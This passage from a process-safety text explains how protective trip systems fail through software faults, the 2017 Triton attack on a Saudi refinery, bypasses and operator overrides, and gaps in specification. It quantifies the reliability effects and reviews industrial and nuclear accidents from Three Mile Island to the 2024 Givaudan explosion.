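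Since 1993, NRC policy has required designers of digital protective systems to work out, using realistic assumptions, what would happen in each accident in the safety analysis if a software fault had disabled the trip. If the consequences are unacceptable, the designers must provide another means of protection that the same fault would not disable. This can be ordinary equipment of good enough quality, or an operator's action if there is time for it. For its AP1000 reactor, Westinghouse designed a backup actuation system that uses no software. In 2023 the Commission began to accept risk analysis as an alternative way to justify a design with less diversity.

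Having a second team write another program gives limited protection, because neither program will respond to an accident missing from the specification both teams used. Measuring a different quantity gives better protection. On the example reactor, a relay that trips on high pressure could still work if the temperature trip had the wrong setting, provided that the pressure rises early enough. But the relay is a second device to maintain and another source of spurious trips.

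### The attack on a Saudi refinery

Salem's breakers failed through neglect, but in 2017 attackers interfered with a plant's protective system. E&E News identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast.

On a Saturday in June, the protective system shut down part of the complex for no apparent reason. Its supplier, Schneider Electric, tested the logic solver that had tripped, took it to a laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped, although the control room engineers could see nothing wrong. Investigators then found malicious software, later named Triton, in at least six of the plant's logic solvers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

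The attackers had moved from the company's office network to the plant's own networks. According to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*, they reached the protective system's engineering workstation through a control system that the plant had in some way integrated with it. Investigators concluded that the attackers could also take over the controller, so they could potentially have created a condition that required the protective system to act and disabled its response.

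The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the US indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to stop the protective system from working while everything appeared normal, and that a fault in the attack caused two automatic shutdowns. The allegations have not yet been proved in court.

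*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the safe shutdown to a failed check of the program code. Designing the equipment to trip when it detected an internal fault therefore protected the plant from an attack as well as from ordinary breakdowns. But the plant was also lucky that the attackers made a mistake. Otherwise, they might have stayed hidden until the plant next needed the protective system. The plant had missed an earlier chance to find them because everyone treated the trip in June as an equipment fault.

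### Why failure rates do not cover an attacker

PFD calculations assume that a trip's hidden faults are independent of when the process needs it. If the example reactor's controller overfeeds it once in 10 years and the trip fails on one demand in 200, the two coincide once in 2,000 years. An attacker who controls both systems can disable the trip and then overfeed the reactor, so the likelihood of such an attack cannot be estimated by multiplying the two figures.

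Redundancy helps less against an attacker than against random faults, because an attacker who can alter one logic solver can often alter identical ones in the same way. Proof tests may miss the change if the altered program behaves normally until a moment the attacker chooses. Engineers cannot derive a reliable failure rate from past attacks, because there have been few of them and attackers change their methods. A spring-loaded relief valve remains useful against these attacks because nobody can reach it through a network.

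The second edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the protective system. The company must identify the equipment at risk, the threats to it at each stage of its life, the possible consequences and any extra protection needed. The assessment covers mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. Derbyshire notes that a company may assess individual safety functions instead of the whole system. Assessing functions individually seems unwise when they share a logic solver or a workstation, because one intrusion could disable them all.

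Derbyshire also criticised the standard for asking companies to identify threats without telling them what to do in later stages. The published edition does require a design that can withstand the identified risks, but it leaves the methods to other documents, mainly the IEC 62443 series on industrial security. That series grades protection by the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker it should resist. Its security levels run from 1 to 4, as SILs do, but they do not correspond to probabilities, so an analyst cannot use them in a layer of protection analysis.

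### The case for integrated systems

Despite these risks, many companies buy the controller and the protective system from one supplier and connect them closely. Engineers learn one set of tools, the plant stocks fewer kinds of spare parts, and nobody has to write and maintain an interface between two makes of equipment. Operators can see trips, bypasses and process readings on one screen. After a shutdown, a single record timed by one clock shows the order of events, which would have been useful at Salem on 22 February.

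Integration also improves diagnostics. If a computer continually compares the controller's temperature reading with the trip's, it can raise an alarm when they differ by more than 3 °C. For example, a trip sensor with 0.5 dangerous undetected failures per million hours contributes 0.0022 to the PFD if it is proof-tested yearly. If the comparison reveals every such failure and technicians repair each one within three days, the contribution falls to about 0.00004. This is the best case, because the comparison misses anything that shifts both readings equally.

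Almost all of these benefits require only that information flow out of the protective system. A plant can send the system's readings and event records through a one-way link that prevents commands from coming back. It can also keep a separate workstation for the trip programs and connect it only when an engineer has authorised work to do. Many logic solvers also have a physical key switch that blocks program changes. E&E News reported that the attackers at Petro Rabigh could overwrite only the logic solvers that staff had left in programming mode.

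The savings on training and spares are harder to keep, because they depend on using the same equipment for the controller and the protective system. A small plant may reasonably do this for a SIL 1 function, since technicians may make more mistakes with a second make of equipment that they rarely handle. But if the controller can start an accident that only the trip would stop, a fault common to both products could burst the vessel, and a second set of spares costs little by comparison.

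## Bypasses and overrides

A plant's own staff can disable a safety function with a key or a password, whereas the attackers at Petro Rabigh had to get through two networks to reach the protective system. Staff sometimes have good reason to disable a safety function, and engineers call this a bypass if the plant keeps running while the function is disabled. "Override", "inhibit" and "force" often mean the same thing.

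### Why plants need bypasses

Technicians need bypasses for testing, because a full test of the example reactor's trip would otherwise close the feed valve and stop production. Repairs can also require a bypass. If a sensor fails and there is no spare channel, the plant must either stop or run without that safety function until a technician replaces the sensor. A short repair with the plant running may be safer than stopping, because a shutdown and restart take the process through unusual conditions.

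During start-up, a process can't meet some of its normal limits. A pump that trips on low outlet pressure could never start without a bypass, because the pressure stays low until the pump is running. Designers can build the bypass into the logic, which might disable the trip for the first 20 seconds and then restore it automatically.

Pressurised-water reactors have a similar arrangement. One of their trips acts if power exceeds about 25 per cent. This is useful during start-up but would keep the reactor from reaching full power, so operators may block the trip once power has passed about 10 per cent. The protective system restores it automatically when power falls back below that level.

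In an authorised bypass, a responsible person approves disabling a safety function for a stated reason and a limited time, and staff take other precautions until the function is back in service. Staff may also defeat a function informally, for example by borrowing a supervisor's password or wedging a switch. Anyone who then assesses the plant's risks will count on protection that isn't there.

An operator can also overrule a protective action that has already started, for example by reopening the feed valve after a trip. The operator usually has only minutes to decide and confusing information to work from, whereas a planned bypass allows time for analysis.

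### What a bypass does to reliability

During a bypass, a safety function's PFD is 1, because it can't act at all. Suppose the example reactor's trip has a PFD of 0.0044 and staff bypass it for 1 per cent of the running time, or about 88 hours a year. Its average PFD is then

0.99 × 0.0044 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0144

This is more than three times the original figure, and it lowers the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1. To stay within the target of 0.005, the company can allow only about 5 hours of bypass a year. Two proof tests of two hours each would use 4 of those hours.

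Better equipment hardly helps if staff bypass the whole function. With two channels, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) then rises from 0.00096 to 0.011, almost as high as with one channel. But if technicians bypass one channel at a time, the other can still trip the reactor during maintenance, and the PFD rises only to about 0.00104.

These averages assume that demands are equally likely at any hour. But bypasses are common during start-up, when equipment has just come back from maintenance and operators are adjusting many things at once. The table shows the effect of a larger share of demands falling within the same 88 hours. The last column covers only bursts that begin with a controller fault, as in the original calculation. The company tolerates one burst in 200,000 years.

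| Use of bypasses | Average PFD | Vessel bursts about once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 | 230,000 years |
| 88 hours, demands spread evenly | 0.014 | 70,000 years |
| 88 hours, with 5% of demands | 0.054 | 18,000 years |
| 88 hours, with 20% of demands | 0.20 | 4,900 years |

In the last row, the trip no longer qualifies even for SIL 1. Hours in bypass are therefore a poor measure of risk unless the company also knows what the plant was doing at the time.

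### How bypasses become routine

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) cites a 2007 guide by the Center for Chemical Process Safety on why people disable safety functions. The reasons include maintenance, troubleshooting, intermittent faults, higher production and convenience. According to the guide, people may also forget to restore a function, particularly when a new shift takes over.

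Spurious trips also encourage bypassing, and staff can mistake a real warning for a spurious trip. If a trip acts repeatedly and nobody can find a dangerous condition, staff may blame the trip when the cause is elsewhere in the process.

Poor design has a similar effect. If operators can't start the plant without bypassing an interlock, they will learn to bypass it every time.

Years without an accident are weak evidence that this is safe, even though they seem to confirm it. If the example reactor needs its trip once in 10 years and each start-up involves a 20-hour bypass, the chance of a demand during any one bypass is only about 1 in 4,400, assuming that start-up is no more dangerous than normal running. Operators could bypass the trip at every start-up of their careers without an accident, and their record would be nearly the same if start-ups were ten times as dangerous.

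### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Eight others needed treatment or examination for possible chemical exposure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes how operators had come to bypass the interlock that should have prevented the explosion.

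The vessel, called a residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Because this reaction gives off heat, the methomyl had to enter a large volume of solvent hot enough to destroy it immediately. In cooler solvent it would build up and could later react all at once. An interlock kept the feed valve shut until the vessel reached its minimum temperature of about 135 °C.

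More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some operators therefore bypassed the interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cold, opened the feed valve by hand and let the heat of the reaction make up the difference. Earlier start-ups done this way had gone well.

The August start-up was the first with a new vessel and a new control system. Staff had not filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. The operators bypassed the temperature interlock as usual. The programmers had also left bypassed an interlock that should have kept the feed valve shut until liquid was circulating. At about 4 a.m., an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty vessel. Faults elsewhere in the unit had raised the waste's methomyl content from a normal level of about 22 per cent to as much as 40 per cent.

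By early evening, the contents were at 60 to 65 °C, about 70 degrees below the required temperature. A closed valve was keeping steam out of the heater, but the methomyl and another chemical in the waste began to decompose, and the operator took the rising temperature as a sign that the heater was working. The vessel burst at 10:33 p.m., killing two workers who had gone to find out why its pressure was rising.

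The operators were used to the temperature falling a few degrees short, but the bypass removed the temperature limit completely. If engineers had analysed the problem and approved a lower setting of 125 °C, the interlock would still have kept the feed valve shut at 65 °C. A better heater would have removed the reason for the bypass.

The bypass also made the vessel's relief system ineffective, because its designers had assumed that the interlocks would be active and the methomyl would be dilute. It would therefore have been wrong to count the interlock and the relief system as separate protection layers.

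During that start-up, operators had also bypassed the high-liquid-level trip on the same unit's centrifuges, which separate methomyl crystals from liquid. The trip kept stopping the centrifuges, and operators treated this as an equipment problem. The levels were high because the methomyl had not crystallised, and the same fault was sending concentrated methomyl towards the residue treater.

The company had several chances to discover the practice. In its 2005 hazard study, the team noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control system, but made no recommendation about access and assumed that the interlock would work. In 1993, under a previous owner, an explosion in the unit had killed a worker, and investigators had recommended revising the procedure for bypassing interlocks, including during start-up.

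Official accounts conflict on how much Bayer's managers knew about interlock bypasses. According to the final report, they were too far removed from the process to realise that some operators bypassed critical interlocks. But in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), investigations manager John Vorderbrueggen said that earlier bypasses had happened "with managers' knowledge". The final report also describes supervisors commonly leaving their passwords logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety functions during start-up. At least some supervisors must have known, then, even if more senior managers did not.

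### Kuraray, 2018

Kuraray America makes a plastic from ethylene, a flammable gas, at its plant in Pasadena, Texas. On 19 May 2018, operators were restarting a reactor after scheduled maintenance. They couldn't transfer liquid out of it because someone had left a manual valve closed, and while looking for the cause they disabled the reactor's high-pressure interlock. The interlock would have opened a valve fully to send more chilled liquid through a heat exchanger and reduce the pressure.

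The start-up continued with the interlock disabled, so it did not act when the pressure rose too high, and the emergency relief valve opened. The valve worked as designed, but its outlet pipe pointed horizontally towards an area where contractors were working. More than a tonne of ethylene escaped in under three minutes. Welding probably ignited it, and 23 workers were injured, some of them while jumping from upper floors to escape.

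Kuraray had a written procedure for bypassing interlocks, but its staff did not use it. OSHA cited the company for this, and Kuraray later told the agency it had corrected the problem. The operators were also under great strain. In the three and a half hours before the release, two of them received a total of 552 alarms, about 80 an hour each.

It is unclear how much the interlock would have helped. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board identified 17 safety issues, including operating instructions that called for a higher pressure than the start-up procedure allowed. Redirecting the relief pipe would have protected the workers even with the interlock disabled.

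In 2004, a bypassed interlock at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, allowed a reactor's bottom valve to open while the reactor was full, hot and under pressure. The escaping vapour exploded and killed five workers.

### Three Mile Island

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode a protective action that had started correctly. The main account is the October 1979 report of the commission President Carter appointed to investigate the accident.

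On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor tripped within seconds. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. The indicator light in the control room showed the electrical command to the valve rather than its position, so the operators believed the valve had closed.

About two minutes later, the protective system detected low pressure and started pumping in emergency cooling water at about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. The operators then saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that normally contains some steam to absorb changes in pressure. Their training had stressed that they should never let this tank fill with water. After two or three minutes, they stopped one of the emergency pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons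 a minute.

The high water level in the pressuriser was misleading because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into it, while the reactor as a whole was losing coolant. About half of the core eventually melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The Three Mile Island operators who cut back the emergency cooling were following a rule that made sense in normal running. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on Kuraray, so it would be unfair to call their action simple carelessness. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at the reactors' supplier had warned that operators needed better instructions, but the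 warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

Someone had also left two valves closed in the emergency supply to the steam generators, probably after a test two days earlier. The emergency pumps started, but no water reached the generators until an operator noticed the valves eight minutes later. The commission found that this delay did not greatly affect the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

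The NRC afterwards set specific conditions for stopping emergency cooling at plants of this design. Among other things, the coolant normally had to be at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they now had to check a measurement that showed whether the core had enough cooling.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine is often blamed on the disabling of protective systems. On 26 April 1986, staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the reactor's cooling pumps. They had disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked several trips, including one that would have shut down the reactor when its turbines stopped.

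The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, published its first account of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The group relied mainly on Soviet information and put most of the blame on the operators. Its revised report of 1992, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The report included a later Soviet commission's findings that the rules allowed staff to block the turbine trip at low power, and that disconnecting the emergency cooling did not contribute to the explosion.

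The rules' minimum for control rods remaining in the core mattered more, but no automatic trip or interlock enforced it. The operators had withdrawn almost all of the rods to keep the reactor running at low power. The designers had not made clear to them how important this minimum was for a safe shutdown.

When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods began to enter the core. Graphite sections below the rods' neutron-absorbing parts displaced water, which briefly strengthened the chain reaction in the lower core and probably helped start the power surge that destroyed the reactor. The blocked turbine trip would have inserted the same rods about half a minute earlier, when the core was in a similar state, so leaving it active might not have prevented the accident.

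Chernobyl is weaker evidence than Bayer of the danger of bypasses, because the plant had no trip for the most dangerous condition. The disabled trips do show how willing the staff were to keep the test going.

### Limits on how long a bypass may last

The second edition of IEC 61511 requires a maximum time for each bypass and compensating measures, which are temporary precautions that make up for the missing protection. Before relying on them, a company has to analyse the hazards and show that the measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, and before they remove it.

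For example, the company might assign an operator solely to watch a separate thermometer on the reactor and, if necessary, stop the feed with a manual valve. If this measure fails one time in ten, an 88-hour bypass raises the trip's average PFD to about 0.0054 instead of 0.0144. That is still slightly above the target, so the company would also have to shorten the bypass or find a more reliable measure.

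The standard doesn't set a maximum number of hours for a bypass. Kenexis, a consultancy specialising in protective systems, recommends basing the limit on the repair time or test interval that engineers assumed when they calculated the trip's probability of failure on demand. Otherwise, a trip that meets its target in the calculation may be out of service for far longer than the calculation allows.

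Derbyshire had often found the assumed repair time of eight hours too optimistic. Suppose the reactor's sensor needs replacing once every 10 years. An eight-hour bypass adds only about 0.0001 to the trip's PFD, but if the plant waits two weeks for a new sensor, the bypass adds 0.0038 and the total rises to 0.0082. The second edition therefore also requires companies to identify the spare parts they need and keep them available.

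The technical specifications of American nuclear plants set fixed limits on how long equipment can be out of service, called allowed outage times or completion times. If staff can't restore the equipment in time, they must take a specified action, often shutting down the reactor. At many Westinghouse reactors, for example, operators have 72 hours to deal with a failed channel in most reactor trip functions.

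When a channel fails, reactor operators normally place it in its tripped state instead of bypassing it. In a system that needs trip signals from two of four channels, the failed channel then supplies one, and any one of the other three can shut down the reactor. This improves protection, but a single false signal now causes a spurious trip. If the operators bypassed the channel, two of the remaining three would have to signal a trip.

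Owners can use risk calculations to request a longer outage time. NRC guidance generally treats an outage as acceptable if it adds less than one in a million to the chance of core damage, along with other conditions. If the missing equipment raises the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per year, the outage can last for

0.000001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.01 years

or about three and a half days. This limits each outage but not how many there are. Ten such outages in a year would add ten times the risk, so plants also have to monitor how long important equipment is out of service in total.

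### Keys, timers and logs

Under IEC 61511, companies must protect bypass switches against unauthorised use, for example with keys or passwords. The standard also tells designers to minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present. It suggests automatic time limits or a cap on simultaneous bypasses only in its notes, so a company can comply without either.

In a common arrangement, an operator selects the bypass on a screen, but the protective system accepts the command only if someone has also turned a physical key. This prevents a controller fault from bypassing a trip by itself. Kenexis points out that the arrangement loses much of its value if staff leave the key turned. The open passwords at Bayer and the logic solvers left in programming mode at Petro Rabigh had the same weakness.

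Automatic expiry deals with forgotten bypasses, but if the timer runs out while a sensor is disconnected, the trip may shut down the plant unnecessarily. A warning before the timer expires gives staff a chance to finish the work or ask for an extension. Kenexis describes a similar problem that arises when the protective system loses contact with the operators' screens. Removing all bypasses automatically may trip a plant that is running normally, but if the system leaves them in place, operators need a physical switch to remove them.

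In *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, Elliott recommends software that prevents operators from removing a bypass when doing so would trip the plant. He works for Schneider Electric, which sells such software. The feature makes sense if the sensor is faulty, but if the reading is correct, the software keeps the trip disabled when the process has crossed its limit. Someone should therefore have to check the reading against another instrument before the bypass continues.

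Elliott's case for keeping electronic records is stronger, because a simple key switch does not record who used it or when, whereas software can show an incoming shift every active bypass and the reason for it. The 2007 guide that investigators cited after the Kuraray fire likewise calls for a list of all disabled functions, time limits, and approval by suitably senior people. It also recommends a permit system to make sure staff restore each function. IEC 61511 now also requires a proof test after a repair.

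Managers can learn more from these records if they count bypasses by cause. If 30 of a plant's 40 bypasses in a year involve the same start-up interlock, stricter approval alone will not solve the problem. At Bayer, such a count would have pointed to the weak heater. After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also recommended that Bayer's hazard studies examine the effects of deliberately bypassing each safeguard.

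There is little public data on how often bypasses are active. Companies seldom publish their logs, and the logs leave out interlocks that were defeated informally. OSHA and the US Environmental Protection Agency had both inspected the Bayer plant before 2008 without finding all of its serious, long-standing problems. The 1 per cent bypass time assumed in the example is therefore only an illustration, and each company needs to measure its own.

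### Should operators be able to stop a trip?

Some engineers argue that operators must be able to overrule a protective system because it can be wrong. A sensor may have failed, or the designers may not have foreseen the situation. A trip can also protect one piece of equipment while endangering something more important. For example, stopping an emergency cooling pump to protect its overheated bearings may destroy the reactor.

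The operator has to tell false trips from genuine ones very reliably. Suppose the example reactor has one genuine trip and one false trip every 10 years, and an operator can cancel either. If the operator judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, the plant avoids about one unnecessary shutdown a decade. But the operator also cancels one genuine trip in 20, which raises the PFD from 0.0044 to about 0.054. To keep the PFD below 0.005, the operator could cancel no more than about one genuine trip in 1,700.

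Few people could tell a false trip from a real one under pressure, particularly when a shutdown costs money and most of the instruments look normal. The American standard for reactor protection, IEEE 603, therefore requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. Operators can return the equipment to normal only afterwards, by a separate deliberate action. Two-out-of-three voting would remove about nine-tenths of the false trips without anyone having to decide which trips are false.

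This rule suits actions that finish quickly, such as dropping the control rods. Emergency cooling may have to run for hours, and someone must eventually reduce or stop it. Engineers can write down in advance which measurements justify doing so, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island.

Designers can also settle some conflicts between trips in advance. Emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants have trips that protect the engines from damage. When a generator starts in an emergency, the control logic usually bypasses most of these trips, because losing an engine is better than losing power for cooling. It keeps a few, such as the overspeed trip, because overspeed can destroy the engine and cut off the power anyway.

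## Accidents that the installed limits did not cover

A bypass removes protection a plant already has. A protective system can also fail to prevent an accident when it is in service and every part works, because nobody designed it for that event.

A reliability calculation does not reveal such a gap, because the probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers only the demands that the designers thought of. Suppose the example reactor meets its target of 5 bursts in a million years for the causes the designers listed. If an unlisted cause bursts the vessel once in 10,000 years, the true rate is 105 in a million years, or 21 times the target, and improving the trip would barely reduce it.

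### Thirty-four incidents sorted by cause

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorted incidents by main cause in *Out of control* (2003), its guide for people who design, make and use control systems. The analysis dates from the first edition, published in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results for 34 incidents. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages.

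| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Leaving a hazard out of the specification is a systematic failure, so proof tests will not reveal it.

Press reports emphasised the share of failures that were present before operation began. *60% of control system accidents `are waiting to happen`* gives this share as about 60 per cent, although the shares for specification, design and installation add up to 65 per cent.

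Neither figure is precise. The 34 incidents were not a random sample, because HSE used them as case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. The guide also covers control systems in general, not only protective systems. HSE said in 2003 that the findings still applied despite advances in technology. That is plausible for the kinds of mistake, since people still write specifications, but the percentages may well have changed.

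### A flow meter in the wrong place

A sensor can work correctly and still measure the wrong thing. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the alarm did not sound because trapped water kept up the pressure in the pipe. The designers wanted to know whether water was available, but the sensor measured only the pressure in the pipe.

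A similar mismatch contributed to a fire at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, on 19 November 2023. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes the accident in *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025).

In a fired heater, burners heat a liquid as it flows through metal tubes. The liquid also cools the tubes, which can overheat and burst if the flow drops too far. At Martinez, the protective system was supposed to cut the fuel to all the burners when the flow was too low.

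The heater received a mixture of diesel and hydrogen. Instruments cannot reliably measure the flow of liquid and gas together, so the designers had placed separate meters upstream of the point where the two streams joined. Some piping used only for start-up was connected between the meters and the heater. It had two hand-operated valves, A and B.

Operators first warmed the unit with hydrogen alone, which came through the start-up piping. The procedure did not clearly specify whether to open valve A or valve B, and both ended up open. When the operators later switched to diesel, they closed only valve A. Most of the diesel then flowed backwards through valve B and around the heater.

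The protective system's meter still showed enough flow because the diesel passed through it before branching off. A second meter, on the start-up piping, could not register reverse flow, so it read zero, as the operators expected. A zero reading there should have shut down the heater, but that interlock was disabled, probably because the line normally carried no flow.

The diversion first happened on 11 November, and the tubes became unusually hot. A supervisor was asked to check them with an infrared camera but misunderstood and scanned the outside of the heater instead. Several hours later, a fire elsewhere in the unit interrupted the start-up for several days. Technical staff then heard about the scan, reviewed the data and concluded that the temperature sensors might have failed. Nobody formally checked the valve positions before the next start-up attempt.

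On the night of 18 November, the protective system shut down the heater once, correctly, when a burner lost its flame. Operators relit four burners at about 11:15 p.m. Two of them had plates covering their air intakes, so some of the fuel probably burned higher up, around tubes that already had too little diesel flowing through them. High-temperature alarms began at about 11:30. The operators increased the diesel flow to cool the tubes, but the extra diesel also bypassed the heater.

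By 12:20 a.m., nine of the heater's 13 temperature indicators were in alarm. The hottest tubes were above 925 °C, more than 300 degrees over their design temperature, and a minute later one of them burst. Colleagues had sent a field operator to turn off burners by hand, and he suffered third-degree burns to over 80 per cent of his body.

Staff could have shut down the heater from the control room at any time. But Marathon's procedures called for troubleshooting when tubes were hot, and set no tube temperature at which staff had to shut the heater down. The only temperature limit that required a shutdown was for the fluid leaving the tubes, and the fluid never reached it. Marathon later lowered this limit from 593 to 454 °C. According to the CSB, an alarm at the lower limit would have sounded less than two minutes before the tube burst, but Marathon allows operators up to five minutes to respond.

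The CSB recommended that Marathon and the American Petroleum Institute, which publishes refinery standards, require protection wherever piping branches off between a flow meter and a heater, and suggested position indicators and interlocks on the branch valves. It also asked for tube temperature limits at which operators must stop troubleshooting, clear the area and take a predetermined action, such as shutting down the heater remotely. Marathon removed valve B, fitted a position indicator to valve A, and added two check valves of different types to block reverse flow.

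This accident could fit in at least three rows of the HSE table because the specification did not address reverse flow, Marathon had rebuilt the unit, and operators left a valve open.

### A furnace that was shut off but still lit

A plant may be well protected in normal operation but much less protected when part of it is out of service. On 4 June 2025, an ethane-cracking furnace exploded at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. This type of furnace heats ethane until it breaks down into ethylene and other flammable gases, together called cracked gas.

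Furnace 5 was in double isolation, meaning that two closed valves separated it from the rest of the plant, so a leak or mistake at one valve would not let gas through to the furnace. Chemical Processing reports that Shell had assigned the work to a process control engineer who had not done it before and had limited knowledge of the process. Both valves were opened at the same time by mistake. Cracked gas flowed back into the firebox, where the pilot flames were still burning, and exploded.

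Nobody died or suffered serious injury. The damage came to about $95 million, according to the CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026).

Shell's hazard studies had identified this backflow as potentially fatal. Engineered controls that could prevent it were available, but Shell had not configured them to work while the furnace was doubly isolated, so they did not stop the gas. Shell relied instead on 11 administrative controls, all of which depended on workers and managers following procedures.

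The same few people may write the procedure, assign the work and carry it out, so one misunderstanding can defeat several safeguards at once. If eleven safeguards were independent and each failed one time in ten, they would all fail together once in 100 billion attempts, but relying on the same people can make this more likely. At Monaca, the screen also showed three nearly identical valves whose labels differed mainly in the last digit. Someone who picks the wrong valve on such a screen may well think they have followed every step of the procedure.

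The CSB published its final report on 16 September 2026 and made two recommendations to Shell. The company should find every hazard in the unit that it addresses with administrative controls alone, and add an engineered control or a safer design wherever the hazard could cause serious injury or substantial damage. It should also install an engineered control that prevents backflow "during all modes of furnace operation".

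The report leaves the choice of control to Shell, the furnace's licensor and industry practice. One possibility is an interlock that keeps the second valve shut while the first is open and the pilots are lit. It would have to let the furnace restart, or operators would soon ask for a bypass.

### Sugar that made its own gas

On 12 November 2024, a reactor exploded at the caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, that Givaudan operated through its subsidiary D.D. Williamson, killing two employees and seriously injuring three. Unlike Shell, the plant had not even listed its hazard.

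The plant made colouring by heating sugar syrup with other ingredients. As the sugar broke down, it gave off heat and carbon dioxide. A vent valve released the gas along with steam, which carried heat away. If the pressure still rose to about 5.2 bar, a metal disc would burst and a relief valve behind it would open.

The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) reconstructs the last 18 minutes:

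| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:39 p.m. | The vent valve closes without a command |
| 2:40 | The controller orders it fully open, but it stays shut |
| 2:47 | The temperature passes its target of 149 °C and the steam heating stops |
| 2:48 | Cooling water starts |
| 2:54 | The disc bursts and the relief valve opens; the pressure dips, then rises again |
| 2:57 | The reactor explodes at about 16 bar, over three times its rated pressure |

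The vent valve had a spring that should have opened it if it lost air. Investigators could not determine why it stayed shut, partly because they never found the device that controlled its air supply.

The relief system worked as designed but was too small. The CSB's consultants calculated that a relief valve for this reaction needed an opening of at least 108 square centimetres, but the installed valve had an opening of 27. The burst disc would have provided enough capacity without the valve behind it.

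The company had come close to finding the hazard. After a vessel exploded at the same site in 2003 and killed a worker, the company commissioned a hazard study, which was completed in 2008. The study covered high pressure and a blocked vent valve, but not the decomposition of sugar. It also recommended testing how two other ingredients reacted. In 2012, the company tested Product 034, the recipe that contained them, and found a sharp rise in temperature and pressure.

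D.D. Williamson treated this as a property of Product 034 alone. It did not identify the ingredient responsible, and it enlarged the relief valves only on the two reactors that made that product. After the 2024 explosion, the CSB heated the sugar syrup without the other ingredients and got a similar result. The syrup began to decompose at about 131 °C, well below the reactor's normal target temperature.

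Reactor 6, the one that exploded, was installed in 2021. Its designers knew nothing about the 2012 test and copied the relief system of Reactor 2, which had kept its small valve. Reviewers of the change noted that it needed a hazard study, but the plant skipped the study because the design was a copy.

Copying one of the enlarged valves might not have been enough either, because their openings were about 66 square centimetres, less than two-thirds of the area the consultants calculated for Reactor 6.

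The plant had written limits for pressure and temperature, and its procedures required everyone to evacuate if the reactor exceeded them. But the limits had no alarms, and operators had not been trained well enough to understand the danger. They stayed to look for the fault. The two who died were in a control room about 12 metres from the reactor.

The CSB recommended that Givaudan have outside specialists test at least one recipe of every product type, study the hazards at each caramel plant and size the relief systems from the results. It also asked Givaudan's syrup supplier to add the decomposition hazard to its safety data sheets. Another supplier had already included the hazard in its sheet for a similar syrup.

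### A high level with no trip

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured about 180. BP's interim *Texas City investigation report* identifies the main equipment as the raffinate splitter, a distillation column that separated components of petrol, and a blowdown drum with a stack. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its final report in 2007.

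Operators were restarting the column, which was about 52 metres tall and normally held only a few metres of liquid at the bottom. During the night, a high-level alarm sounded, but a second, separate level alarm failed to sound. In the morning, operators resumed the feed, and liquid entered for more than three hours while almost none left. The column had no trip to stop the feed when the liquid level was high.

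The level instrument covered only about the bottom 3 metres. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a float. Once liquid covered the float completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. As the contents warmed and became less dense, the displayed level slowly fell while the real level climbed to about 48 metres.

Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the column, and its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves further down. The valves opened as designed and the column did not burst, but they discharged into the blowdown drum, whose stack was open to the air. Hot liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. Most of the victims were in or around temporary office trailers close by.

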